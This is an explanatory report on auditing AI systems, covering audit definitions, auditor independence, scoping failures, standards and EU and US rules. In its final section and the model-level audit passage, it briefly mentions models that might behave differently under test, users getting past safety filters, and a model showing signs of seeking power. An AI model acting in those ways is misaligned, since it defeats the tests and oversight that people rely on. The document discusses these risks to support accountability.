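# Internal Audit and Assurance of AI Systems: What Audits Can Verify and Whether They Improve Accountability

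## What an AI audit is and what it is supposed to achieve

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an independent examination of the system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria, with a reported conclusion. AI auditors take their vocabulary from accounting and many of their test methods from social science. Some organisations use their own audit staff and others hire a firm. Journalists and academics often audit systems without asking the owner's permission. An audit can cover anything from a single hiring tool to a whole company's safety and security practices.

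### Audit, assurance and accountability

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, gives the standard example from finance, in which an accounting firm such as KPMG or EY evaluates whether a company has prepared its financial statement in line with a recognised accounting standard. The statement is the object of the audit. The accounting standard supplies the criteria, meaning the law, standard, policy or claim against which the auditor judges the object. An AI audit has the same parts. Its object might be software that ranks job applicants, and its criterion a limit on how differently the software may treat men and women. A gap between the criteria and what the auditor observed is a finding. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the profession's international standards, defines the term the same way in its *Glossary Comparison* (2024).

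Readers of an audit hope to get assurance from it, meaning evidence-based confidence that a claim they must rely on is true. Under the IIA's definitions, the assurance internal auditors give can be "limited" or "reasonable", depending on the nature, timing and extent of their work, but neither level is a guarantee.

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, illustrates this with Magna Carta, under which twenty-five elected barons could hold the king to account. Any four of them could put an offence to him and claim redress, and the barons could use force if none came. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction, but also notes Lindberg's narrower view that accountability includes only the sanction for failing to answer properly.

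Some definitions of an audit include accountability as a goal. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition by Birhane and colleagues that requires an "implicit or explicit objective of accountability". *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) leaves out that objective and defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually of compliance. The second definition suits a reader who must decide how far to rely on an audit, because it leaves open whether the audit holds anyone accountable.

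An AI audit often does not make anyone accountable for what the system does. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers who screen candidates with automated tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied the law through interviews with auditors and other experts. The auditor computes an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose a tool passes 40 per cent of the men who apply and 20 per cent of the women. The ratio is 0.5, well under the 0.8 that US hiring practice conventionally treats as a warning sign. Once the auditor reports this ratio and the employer posts it, both have met the law's audit requirement. The law does not require the employer to correct the tool or stop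 using it. A rejected candidate might still sue under other law, but the audit does not start that process. On Lindberg's view, the employer is accountable for publishing the ratio, but nobody has had to account for what the tool did to the women.

### What an audit is not

People use "audit" loosely, but related activities such as evaluation and verification have different strengths. An evaluation measures or analyses a property of a model, system or organisation, such as how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and uses "assessment" for any mixture of the two. An audit is one kind of assessment. It may contain dozens of evaluations, but it also needs criteria, an examiner with some independence and a conclusion others can rely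 on.

In an impact assessment, an organisation sets out whom a system might affect and how, usually before deployment. An auditor can later check whether the organisation did this properly. A checklist prompts staff to take or record certain steps, and the same person often does the work and ticks the box. Monitoring measures a system in use, continuously or repeatedly, with alerts when it crosses a limit. It catches changes that a yearly audit would miss, but the people monitoring the system do not have to check whether the limit was right. In a committee review, a standing body such as an ethics board advises on a project or decides whether it goes ahead, and tends to rely on what the project team tells it. An auditor gathers evidence independently and ordinarily has no power to stop a project.

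In practice, the label "audit" is unreliable. Schuett counts METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an auditor, while acknowledging that METR regards itself as a research organisation. Readers can better judge whether a piece of work is an audit by its object, criteria and conclusion than by its label.

### First, second and third parties

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), which drew on 152 survey responses and ten interviews, classifies AI audits by the auditor's relationship to the audited organisation. Internal teams carry out first-party audits. These teams have the best access and are well placed to get problems fixed, but the public rarely learns what they found or whether anyone followed their advice. One exception became public in 2018, after an internal review at Amazon found that a hiring algorithm discriminated against women and the company abandoned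 it.

Contractors carry out second-party audits. Two such audits, both for vendors of candidate-screening software, led to disputes that were more about what the client did with the audit than about the auditor's competence. The researchers Wilson and Mislove, under contract to pymetrics, examined the company's code and tested it on deliberately biased data. The company marketed the result as a "third-party audit", and members of the research community objected in an open letter that pymetrics had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, which reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

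In this scheme, third-party auditors have no contract with the organisation. The best-known case is the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 analysis of a score sold by Northpointe to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that the score falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants. Without a contract, these auditors have no obligations to the organisation, but they often have only black-box access, meaning they can see a system's inputs and outputs but not its internals, training data or records.

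Outside the AI literature, "second party" and "third party" have different meanings. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), uses "second party" mainly for an organisation that audits its suppliers, and "third party" for certification, accreditation and audits required by law or a regulator. Under ISO's usage, a firm that audits a company's accounts under a statute is a third party even though the company pays it, whereas *Who Audits the Auditors?* would class it as a second party. The "third-party" audits that Brundage and colleagues advocate would also be second-party audits under that paper's stricter definition, because they depend on deep access to confidential material, which developers now grant through individually negotiated contracts.

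In practice, an auditor's independence depends on whether it has a stake in the result. A contractor hoping for repeat business has a stake, as does a customer who depends on the supplier. Readers of a "third-party audit" therefore need to know who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could have blocked the report's publication. Contracts and payment rules can limit how much a stake compromises an audit, but calling an audit "third-party" does not mean such safeguards exist.

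### The three lines

Within an organisation, independence depends on reporting lines. The IIA (2020) describes them in its Three Lines Model, which revised the earlier "Three Lines of Defense". The IIA had adopted that earlier version in 2013, according to CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance*. In a bank that uses a model to decide on loans, the first line is the lending unit and the engineers who run the model, who provide the service and are responsible for its risks. Compliance officers and risk specialists form the second line, which advises, monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of both and answers to the board.

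The IIA bases internal audit's independence on that accountability to the board, on unrestricted access to people, resources and data, and on freedom from interference in planning and carrying out the work. To stay independent, internal auditors may not take management decisions, and they must decline to give assurance on anything they are, or recently were, responsible for. If the bank's head of audit also ran its approval process for new models, the board would have to bring in a qualified outsider to examine that process. Second-line staff are never fully independent of management, regardless of their formal reporting lines.

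Boards need internal audit because most of their members work part-time and depend on executives for information. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

"Internal audit" therefore means this specific function in corporate governance, but any audit by insiders in much of the writing on AI. Many of the audit teams that *Who Audits the Auditors?* lists at large technology companies, including groups at Microsoft, Google and Twitter, sat inside engineering departments. Their work counted as first-party auditing, but a team that reports through engineering is not a third line, and a board is mistaken if it treats that team's reports as independent assurance.

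### From account books to algorithms

Law shaped much of modern financial auditing. In the United States, the Securities Act of 1933 generally required companies selling securities to the public to have their financial statements certified by independent accountants. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, placed auditors under outside supervision. Internal audit developed alongside financial auditing as an organisation's check on itself. In both kinds of audit, the auditor works with the organisation's records and usually with its cooperation.

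Algorithm auditing began in a more adversarial tradition. Social scientists had long run audit studies to detect discrimination. In the method Kun describes, two testers who match in everything but, say, ethnicity approach the same landlord, and the researchers record any difference in treatment over many such pairs. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed similar audits of algorithms, with methods that ranged from reading the code to sending in real or simulated users. ProPublica's analysis followed in 2016. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial face-analysis products, and a follow-up study in 2019 examined how the companies had responded.

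All these auditors examined products already in use, so any harm they found had already reached people. Verma and colleagues point out that when an external audit comes after deployment, remedies come late and harm can spread in the meantime. Around 2020, researchers turned to auditing inside the company, before release. Raji and colleagues published the best-known procedure, SMACTR, in 2020. Internal auditing was meant to give auditors access to the system while there was still time to prevent harm, but it gave up much of the independence of an external audit.

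Legislators acted at about the same time. New York City passed its hiring law in 2021, and the European Union's Digital Services Act now requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits. The most recent proposals further expand what audits cover. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the developers of the most capable models as whole organisations, including the systems they use only internally, their information security and how they make safety decisions.

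### Why audits came to look like the gold standard

The argument for AI audits draws on an analogy with financial audits. Investors cannot inspect a company's ledgers, the company has reasons to present its finances favorably, and much of the evidence is confidential. An independent professional therefore examines the private records and publishes a conclusion that outsiders can use. Brundage and colleagues see the same problem at leading AI developers. They argue that publishing more would not solve it, since many details that bear on safety are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They also argue that self-assessment would not solve it, because the companies that judge whether a system is safe to release are also competing on speed and market position.

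Several groups want AI audits. Groves reports that regulators in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK already have powers to audit algorithms, though the Australian and Dutch regulators have used theirs sparingly. Buyers would save money if they could share one credible assessment instead of each investigating a supplier. Some insurers exclude AI-related harm from their policies because they lack good data on the risk, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply that data. They also expect audits to help companies that deployed an audited system show in court that they took reasonable care. These are plausible forecasts of what audits would do if they worked. They help explain the demand for audits but are weak evidence that audits deliver these benefits.

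AI audits differ most from financial audits in the features that make financial audits strong. A financial auditor has a detailed standard to apply and the backing of a licensed profession, whereas the technology sector, Groves writes, lacks formal standards of practice, certification schemes and professional bodies for algorithm auditing. Accounts also cover a period that has ended, while an AI system keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when it was reached may mislead within days or weeks. Finally, a company's accounts contain claims in a prescribed form that an auditor can check, but many organisations that use AI have never written down what their system is supposed to do in enough detail for an auditor to test it.

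### Michael Power's objection

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1997) described an "explosion" of auditing in the United Kingdom and North America from the early 1980s, as medical, environmental, teaching and value-for-money audits joined financial audits. Power attributed the growth to political demands for accountability. He strongly criticised the faith placed in auditing, which the book's subtitle describes as ritual.

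Auditors of a large organisation cannot inspect everything it does, so they generally inspect its system of controls. Managers respond by building controls that auditors can inspect. Auditing thus becomes what Power, quoted by Verma and colleagues, calls "an active process of making things auditable". It can then fail in two ways, both of which produce more reassurance than knowledge. The organisation may maintain paperwork for the auditors without changing how it works, or the controls may come to dominate the work, so that staff put their effort into whatever leaves a record.

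In an article for The Independent, published with the earlier pamphlet *The Audit Explosion*, Power wrote that audits, often very demanding ones, are needed against fraud and waste. But he argued that Britain had stretched a narrow idea of audit too far and let it displace other kinds of accountability, especially local and face-to-face ones.

Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, granted that Power's terms had spread remarkably far but disputed that an audit society exists. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answered later criticisms with a model of how the audit trail shapes organisations. Power's original thesis is an interpretation of a period of institutional history and is not based on measurement, so it remains a hypothesis when applied to AI.

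Audit washing occurs when a weak or irrelevant audit makes an inadequate system look trustworthy. At least one case fits this description closely. Jin and colleagues examined five published audits of software that US forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. The developers of the relevant standard, ASB 018, intended auditors to restrict the software's use where testing had shown it to fail. All five audits could pass as compliant, but none set such restrictions. A federal court has nonetheless counted compliance with standards of this kind in favour of admitting the software's results as evidence. Five audits are too few to show how common audit washing is, but they show that an audit can comply with a standard without achieving the standard's purpose.

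### Four conditions

An audit improves accountability only if someone asks the right question, the auditor can get the evidence and reports it truthfully, and someone with power over the organisation acts on the report. Meeting some of these conditions does not make up for missing another. The DNA laboratories had full access, but their audits still did not establish where the software stops being reliable. ProPublica asked a good question and published freely, but had to work from outside. In New York, an employer can keep using a tool even after an auditor has computed the ratio correctly and reported it honestly.

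The last condition is the easiest to dispute, because people who expect an audit may behave better before it starts. Kun cites the political scientist Mark Bovens on officials who anticipate a bad judgment and adjust their conduct. Auditors also told Groves that the New York law, though weak, had led some companies to adopt wider responsible-AI practices. An audit can therefore do some good even when nobody acts on its report. But this effect depends on people expecting consequences, and an organisation that has seen several bad reports ignored has little reason to expect any from the next one.

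## Deciding what is audited and against which standard

Before testing begins, someone has to choose what to audit and the criteria for judging it. Suppose a bank asks for an audit of the model it uses to decide on loans. The auditor could measure how often the model misjudges applicants, examine how staff and software turn its scores into decisions, or review how executives approved it. The bank could describe any of these as an audit of its loan model, but a good result on one would be little evidence of a good result on the others.

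### Model, system and governance

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides AI audits into the same three layers. The paper is written for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, but the layers also fit organisations that only buy AI.

In a model-level audit, the auditor examines the model's behaviour. At a frontier developer, the auditor might check whether the company's tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do, and whether its filters still block harmful answers when a user tries to get around them. This gives the most direct evidence about the source of the risk, but it does not show whether a thief could copy the model and run it without the filters. This evidence also becomes outdated fastest, because users keep finding new ways past safeguards and developers keep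 changing their models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come roughly every 110 days. At that pace, about three would come out between yearly audits.

System-level auditors examine what surrounds the model, including access controls, logs, monitoring and the incident response team. They can check whether a customer's misuse of the live product triggers an alert and whether anyone can then cut that customer off. These checks don't show how often misuse attempts succeed or whether the company should have released the model. The findings stay valid longer than those of a model audit because companies replace logging and access systems less often than models. Auditors can also borrow much of the method from established IT and security auditing.

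A governance-level audit covers who may approve a release, what they knew when they approved it, and whether staff can take a safety concern to the board. Auditors rely mainly on interviews and documents, so this layer is the cheapest and least disruptive to audit. Gomez and colleagues also rate its findings as the most durable. However, a company with good paperwork can still have bad practices. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it had failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited.

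These ratings are the researchers' judgements and will not hold everywhere. Governance findings can quickly go out of date at a fast-growing company such as Anthropic, which, according to Gomez and colleagues, doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. An audit of all three layers gives the best protection, since a weakness in one may show up in another, but it also costs the most. Someone who can afford to audit only one layer should choose it based on the claim they need to rely on. A hospital whose supplier has already tested a diagnostic model thoroughly will probably learn more from an audit of how its own doctors use the results.

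### Ranking what to audit first

An internal audit team cannot examine everything each year, so it needs a way to choose what to audit. In risk-based planning, auditors focus on where the most risk remains after accounting for existing controls. The alternatives are to cover every department in rotation or to audit whatever a regulator asks for.

The auditors first study the organisation's objectives and how much risk it is willing to accept. They then draw up a risk register, which ranks risks by likelihood and impact. Auditors commonly score each from one to five and multiply the two, so a likelihood of three and an impact of five give a score of 15. In an illustrative register by Gomez and colleagues, theft of a model by a state and a catastrophic cyberattack by outside users each score 15, and misuse of an unreleased model inside the company scores 8.

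Next, the auditors list the auditable units, meaning the separate processes, teams or systems that an audit could cover. To find the units that matter for the cyberattack risk, they trace how the attack could come about and mark each point where a control should stop it:

- The company's tests should reveal that the model can help attackers.
- The people who approve the release should weigh that result.
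- Filters should block dangerous answers.
- Monitoring should catch what the filters miss.
- The incident team should contain the damage.

Each of these controls is an auditable unit, and together they span all three layers.

The head of internal audit then proposes a plan, usually for the next year. In the sample plan, auditors spend 100 days on the capability tests in the first quarter, 100 on the filters in the second and 80 on incident response in the third. The plan gives a reason for each choice and lists the information the auditors will need. The board, or a committee acting for it, approves the plan. Board approval makes it harder for managers to steer auditors away from an awkward subject.

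A risk register does not guarantee a good ranking. Much of its information comes from management's own risk reports and incident records, so it may omit dangers that management has overlooked. Multiplying likelihood by impact can also mislead, because a near-certain nuisance (likelihood five, impact three) scores the same as a less likely catastrophe (likelihood three, impact five). Board members should therefore consider whether they agree with the ranking and ask what the auditors left out.

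The plan can also go out of date. According to Gomez and colleagues, the IIA's standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a review every quarter. Internal auditors typically audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two to three years. AI risks can change a lot even within a quarter. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people used its model but still closely directed the operation. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A company that had ranked this risk in the summer would have needed to rank it again.

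### Management standards and what a certificate attests

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI standards, which set out what a system or its vendor must do, from audit standards, which set out how to conduct the audit. An auditor needs both. The IIA's standards, for example, cover how to plan and report an internal audit but don't specify how accurate a diagnostic tool should be.

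The best-known AI standard open to certification is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. A certification body audits the organisation and, if satisfied, certifies that the management system met the standard's requirements within a stated scope. Certification does not establish that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe. A certified company could still sell a poor hiring tool if its process for assessing the tool's risks and deciding how to handle them met the standard.

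A certificate may cover only one division or product line, so a buyer should read its scope first. The organisation also chooses which of the standard's controls apply to it and records its reasons in a "statement of applicability". Without that document, an outsider cannot tell which controls the certification body looked at.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and less exact. It groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) point out in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that NIST asks organisations to document a system's intended purpose, consult relevant outsiders and decide whether to go ahead at all. But the framework sets no pass marks, so two hospitals could both follow it while accepting very different error rates. To audit against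 it, someone must first turn its general outcomes into testable commitments, such as a maximum share of missed diagnoses.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but in most high-risk uses the provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, assesses its own compliance. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education and biometric identification. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider follows an "internal control" procedure for everything on that list except biometrics. This procedure involves no outside body, so it is not an independent audit.

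The rule is stricter for biometric systems. A provider that has fully applied the official European standards, called harmonised standards, may choose between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation designated to assess systems under the Act. A provider must use a notified body if it has applied the standards only in part, or if neither harmonised standards nor the European Commission's substitute specifications exist.

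If AI is part of a product that already has its own safety laws, such as a medical device, the provider follows the procedure in those laws. Including AI does not by itself make an outside assessment compulsory.

A notified body's certificate can last up to four years for the listed uses and five for products. That is a long time for a finding about a model, but the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and a notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate. However, changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. Anyone relying on a three-year-old certificate should ask what has changed since it was issued.

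Under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standardisation committee time to publish the standards that will explain how to comply. The Council of the EU acknowledged that national assessment frameworks had arrived late and made compliance more burdensome than expected. Until the standards are published, an auditor must work from the Act itself and decide what phrases such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy mean for the system in question.

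### Duties on the largest developers

Developers of general-purpose models face separate rules. According to Gomez and colleagues, Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice requires a company that signs to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that its processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. The company may use internal auditors or hire outsiders. The commitment leaves the form of the work so open that two signatories could comply with reviews of very different depth.

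Three US states have also passed laws for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

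A published framework gives an auditor something concrete to test, such as a promise to run certain checks before each release. An auditor who uses the framework as the criterion can establish whether the developer kept its promises. But the developer also wrote those promises, so the auditor would need another criterion to judge whether they were good enough.

For someone who needs to know whether an outside audit is compulsory, this is the position in December 2026:

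| Criteria | Outside audit or assessment | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only to obtain a certificate | Voluntary |
| NIST framework | None | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | For some biometric systems and some products | From December 2027 (listed uses) and August 2028 (products) |
| EU code, Commitment 8 | Optional | Applies to companies that signed |
| California SB 53 | No annual audit | In force since January 2026 |
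| New York RAISE Act | No annual audit | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Law from January 2027, audits from 2028 |

### How a narrow scope produces a clean result

An auditor can carry out every test correctly and still mislead readers if the scope leaves out the part that fails. Ragnedda and Ruiu use the example of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A 2019 study in *Science* found that a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

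An auditor who accepted the objective and checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs could have passed it. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want auditors to ask who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why they thought the proxy was fair. They expect the objection that auditors should not make policy, and reply that choosing the objective is already a policy decision, which auditors should bring into the open. Their paper is an opinion piece, and some of its other proposals, such as examining who controls the computing infrastructure, go well beyond an ordinary audit. But an ordinary audit could ask an organisation to name its proxy and show evidence for it.

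The DNA software audits that Jin and colleagues studied left out the human user. The software compares a crime-scene sample with a suspect's profile and produces a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if someone else did. Before running it, an analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA the sample contains, and a wrong estimate can distort the result. Laboratories test the software before using it in criminal cases. The standard for those tests, ASB 018, dates from 2020.

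The researchers checked five test reports from four laboratories against every mandatory requirement the standard places on laboratories, reading any ambiguity in the laboratory's favour. They also worked out the standard's goals from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and found gaps between those goals and what the laboratories had done at every stage they examined, from scope to reporting.

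Two of the laboratories ran tests using the true number of contributors, which an analyst on a real case would not know. In one of the New York City laboratory's reports, analysts underestimated that number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several false negatives followed. The same laboratory played down some errors by saying that a "trained analyst" would notice them, but it never tested whether analysts do.

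The criteria were weak too. The Maryland State Police laboratory reported false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although it had never stated what it expected. The number of samples also varied widely. To check whether repeated runs gave consistent answers, the Maryland laboratory used one four-person sample, while New York's used eight samples of two to five people. All five reports measured accuracy only on one-person samples, which are among the easiest, although the standard also allows for simple two-person mixtures.

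None of the five reports described an observed failure as unacceptable, and none included restrictions on use. Such restrictions matter in court. In at least two federal cases, judges excluded results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. A judge can't make that comparison if the laboratory sets no range.

The wording of ASB 018 made much of this possible. The standard defines the system as software, or software and hardware, which leaves out the analyst. Laboratories must "address" accuracy under one requirement and evaluate user inputs under another. A laboratory can therefore meet both without measuring how a wrong input affects accuracy.

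The study shows what the standard permits, not necessarily what most laboratories do. All five reports concern the same product, three predate the standard, and only one claims to comply with it. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software.

Auditors can also miss failures that arise from how components interact. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, as a warning. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to handle the errors. Aviation regulators require system-level tests for system-level faults, and Davis and colleagues examined whether AI auditors do anything similar. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits that look beyond the model to how a system's components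 fit together, how people use the system, or how it interacts with other AI systems.

Even in this group, many documents treated measurements of a model as measurements of the whole system. One research team claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma but reported only figures such as the model's sensitivity, the share of real melanomas it detects. Sensitivity would stay the same even if doctors ignored correct warnings or trusted wrong ones. Only 10.3 per cent of the documents assessed whether connected parts were compatible, and only 6.9 per cent assessed whether someone had clear authority over decisions.

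Fewer than 5 per cent of the reviewed studies referred to an established standard or certification, and about two-thirds proposed a method without applying an existing one. The review mainly covers academic work up to November 2024, so commercial auditors may do better. Still, researchers who set out to study whole systems often measured only the model, which is a poor sign.

A model audit also leaves out dependence on suppliers. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. Belo's only recourse was an online form. No test of Claude's answers would have exposed that risk. Only about a quarter of the documents in the review discussed involving outside vendors in the audit, although organisations increasingly build on models they did not make and cannot inspect.

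A scope statement should list what the auditor did not examine, and why. The researchers who audited pymetrics restricted their work to one product, and wrote that knowing what they were not auditing was as important as defining what they were. Without a statement such as "we did not test how recruiters use the scores", a reader who sees a clean result is likely to assume that the auditor checked this too.

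### Fixed rules or the auditor's judgement

One response to vague standards is to write more exact ones. With exact rules, two auditors should reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and an outsider can check their work. But exact rules can make an audit too narrow, as with the single ratio in New York City's hiring law. Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed AI standards are multiplying, contradict one another and soon fall out of date, and that relying on them can do active harm. They propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board, like those in accounting and aviation, to keep revising the rules.

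The history of ASB 018 is a reason for caution about that remedy. A permanent standards board wrote it under national rules that call for openness, balance and consensus, and still left key terms undefined. A standing board can more easily update an old rule than get its members to agree on a demanding one. Vague wording also suits the audited organisations. The three reports that predate ASB 018 would still meet it, so those laboratories had little reason to change anything. Jin and colleagues recommend including people who will not have to follow the standard, such as defence lawyers, to counter its users' preference for flexibility.

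They also suggest a more useful way to divide the work between rules and judgement. A standard can require each laboratory to state its own acceptable error rate before testing, in terms that the results could contradict, rather than set one rate for all laboratories. It can also require them to state which samples they intend to analyse, who will carry out each test and what restrictions will follow from a failure. Auditors can still fit the threshold to the case, but they cannot choose it after seeing the results.

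This seems better than either a fixed number or full discretion, but an organisation could still set itself a lax threshold and pass. Someone outside the project, such as a regulator, a customer or the board, has to be able to reject the threshold before testing starts. The health algorithm's developer would then have had to defend using cost as a measure of need before anyone checked how well the model predicted cost.

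## Choosing the auditor and protecting independence

After deciding what to audit and which criteria to use, an organisation has to choose an auditor. Internal auditors can usually see more of the organisation's work, but external auditors are usually freer to report what they find.

### Three kinds of independence

An auditor's independence depends on who receives their reports, who pays and can dismiss them, and whether they helped build what they are auditing. An auditor may be independent in one of these respects but not in the others.

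The reporting line determines who hears bad news and who could suppress it, and it also affects how much help the auditor gets. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an internal audit lead at a social media company says that risk and compliance was the safest department for an audit team but also the worst, because everybody hates working with it.

Money can compromise an auditor's independence even when the reporting line is good. A head of internal audit may report to the board but still rely on the chief executive for a budget and a bonus. An outside firm wants the next contract. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit consultancy ORCAA, said in the same study that she could not demand disclosure of results because clients would not hire her if she did. An auditor who takes no fee, such as one funded by charity, can still depend on a developer, which can refuse access to its next model. Brundage and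 colleagues warn that this may press evaluators to avoid findings that would lose them access.

Past involvement in the work being audited can compromise external auditors as well as internal ones. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point out that financial auditors may not help prepare the statements they audit. A consultant who designed a developer's safety tests would have the same conflict if later hired to audit those tests, even if the consultant reported to the board.

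### In-house, co-sourced and outsourced audit

An organisation can staff its internal audit function in three ways. It can employ its own auditors. It can co-source, with an in-house head of audit who keeps responsibility but brings in outside specialists for parts of the work. Or it can outsource all the work to an outside firm, which still reports to the organisation's board and not to the public.

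| | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Useful to the board if the reporting line holds, weaker with outsiders | Better if specialists can take disagreements to the board | Less exposed to daily pressure from managers, but the firm may want its contract renewed |
| Expertise | Knows the organisation, may lack AI skills | Fills specific gaps | Has seen other clients, must learn this one |
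| Secrecy | Confidential material stays with employees | Each specialist can see only what the task needs | Outsiders need access to most of the material |
| Cost | Salaries all year | A small permanent team plus fees | Fees for each job, few permanent costs |

Co-sourcing will probably suit most organisations with risky AI systems, because few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett recommends training auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing, but both take time. Whoever leads a mixed team should be accountable for the whole audit, because otherwise each specialist may assume someone else has checked how the parts fit together.

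Auditors from outside the company often get less access than internal ones. In the *Who Audits the Auditors?* survey, no first-party auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or technical parts of the system, while 58 per cent of second-party auditors and 50 per cent of third-party auditors did. The groups were small, with 12 people identifying themselves as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party. But the pattern is unsurprising, because the company controls the evidence and is most willing to share it with people it can discipline.

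An outsider without a contract may also face legal threats. Raji and colleagues describe how New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order. A contract helps, but the company negotiates its terms. HireVue's auditor reviewed documentation for only one of the company's job candidate assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors asked. Some developers of leading models give outsiders access to confidential material, as Anthropic did when the evaluator METR reviewed its risk report, but the developers decide when and on what terms.

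Auditors can be independent of a company and still have access to its confidential information. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and transport, and found that every one gave auditors some access to confidential information. The US standards agency NIST tests face recognition through an interface that lets companies submit models without revealing their inner workings. Outside AI auditors have poor access largely because the law rarely gives them any.

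### The case for internal audit at leading developers

Schuett argued that leading AI developers need an internal audit function at a time when public information suggested that none of them had one. Schuett sees three main benefits, the first of which is finding risk management that does not work.

A developer's safety tests can miss dangers the company didn't test for, and laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who run the tests often also build the model, so they have reasons to play down worrying results. Most tests also record what a model does but not why, which would make them unreliable if a model learned to behave differently under test. Internal auditors could question how the company chooses its tests and interprets the results. They could also hire outside specialists to attack the company's security, and check whether staff follow its safety framework when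 doing so would mean an expensive pause.

Internal auditors would also give the board information that has not passed through management. Schuett cites OpenAI's 2023 crisis, when the board dismissed the chief executive. Board members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett claims that a gap between what executives and the board know can have serious consequences, but does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome at OpenAI.

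Finally, internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to an internal auditor, who is outside the management chain, without making sensitive details public. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical task for internal auditors.

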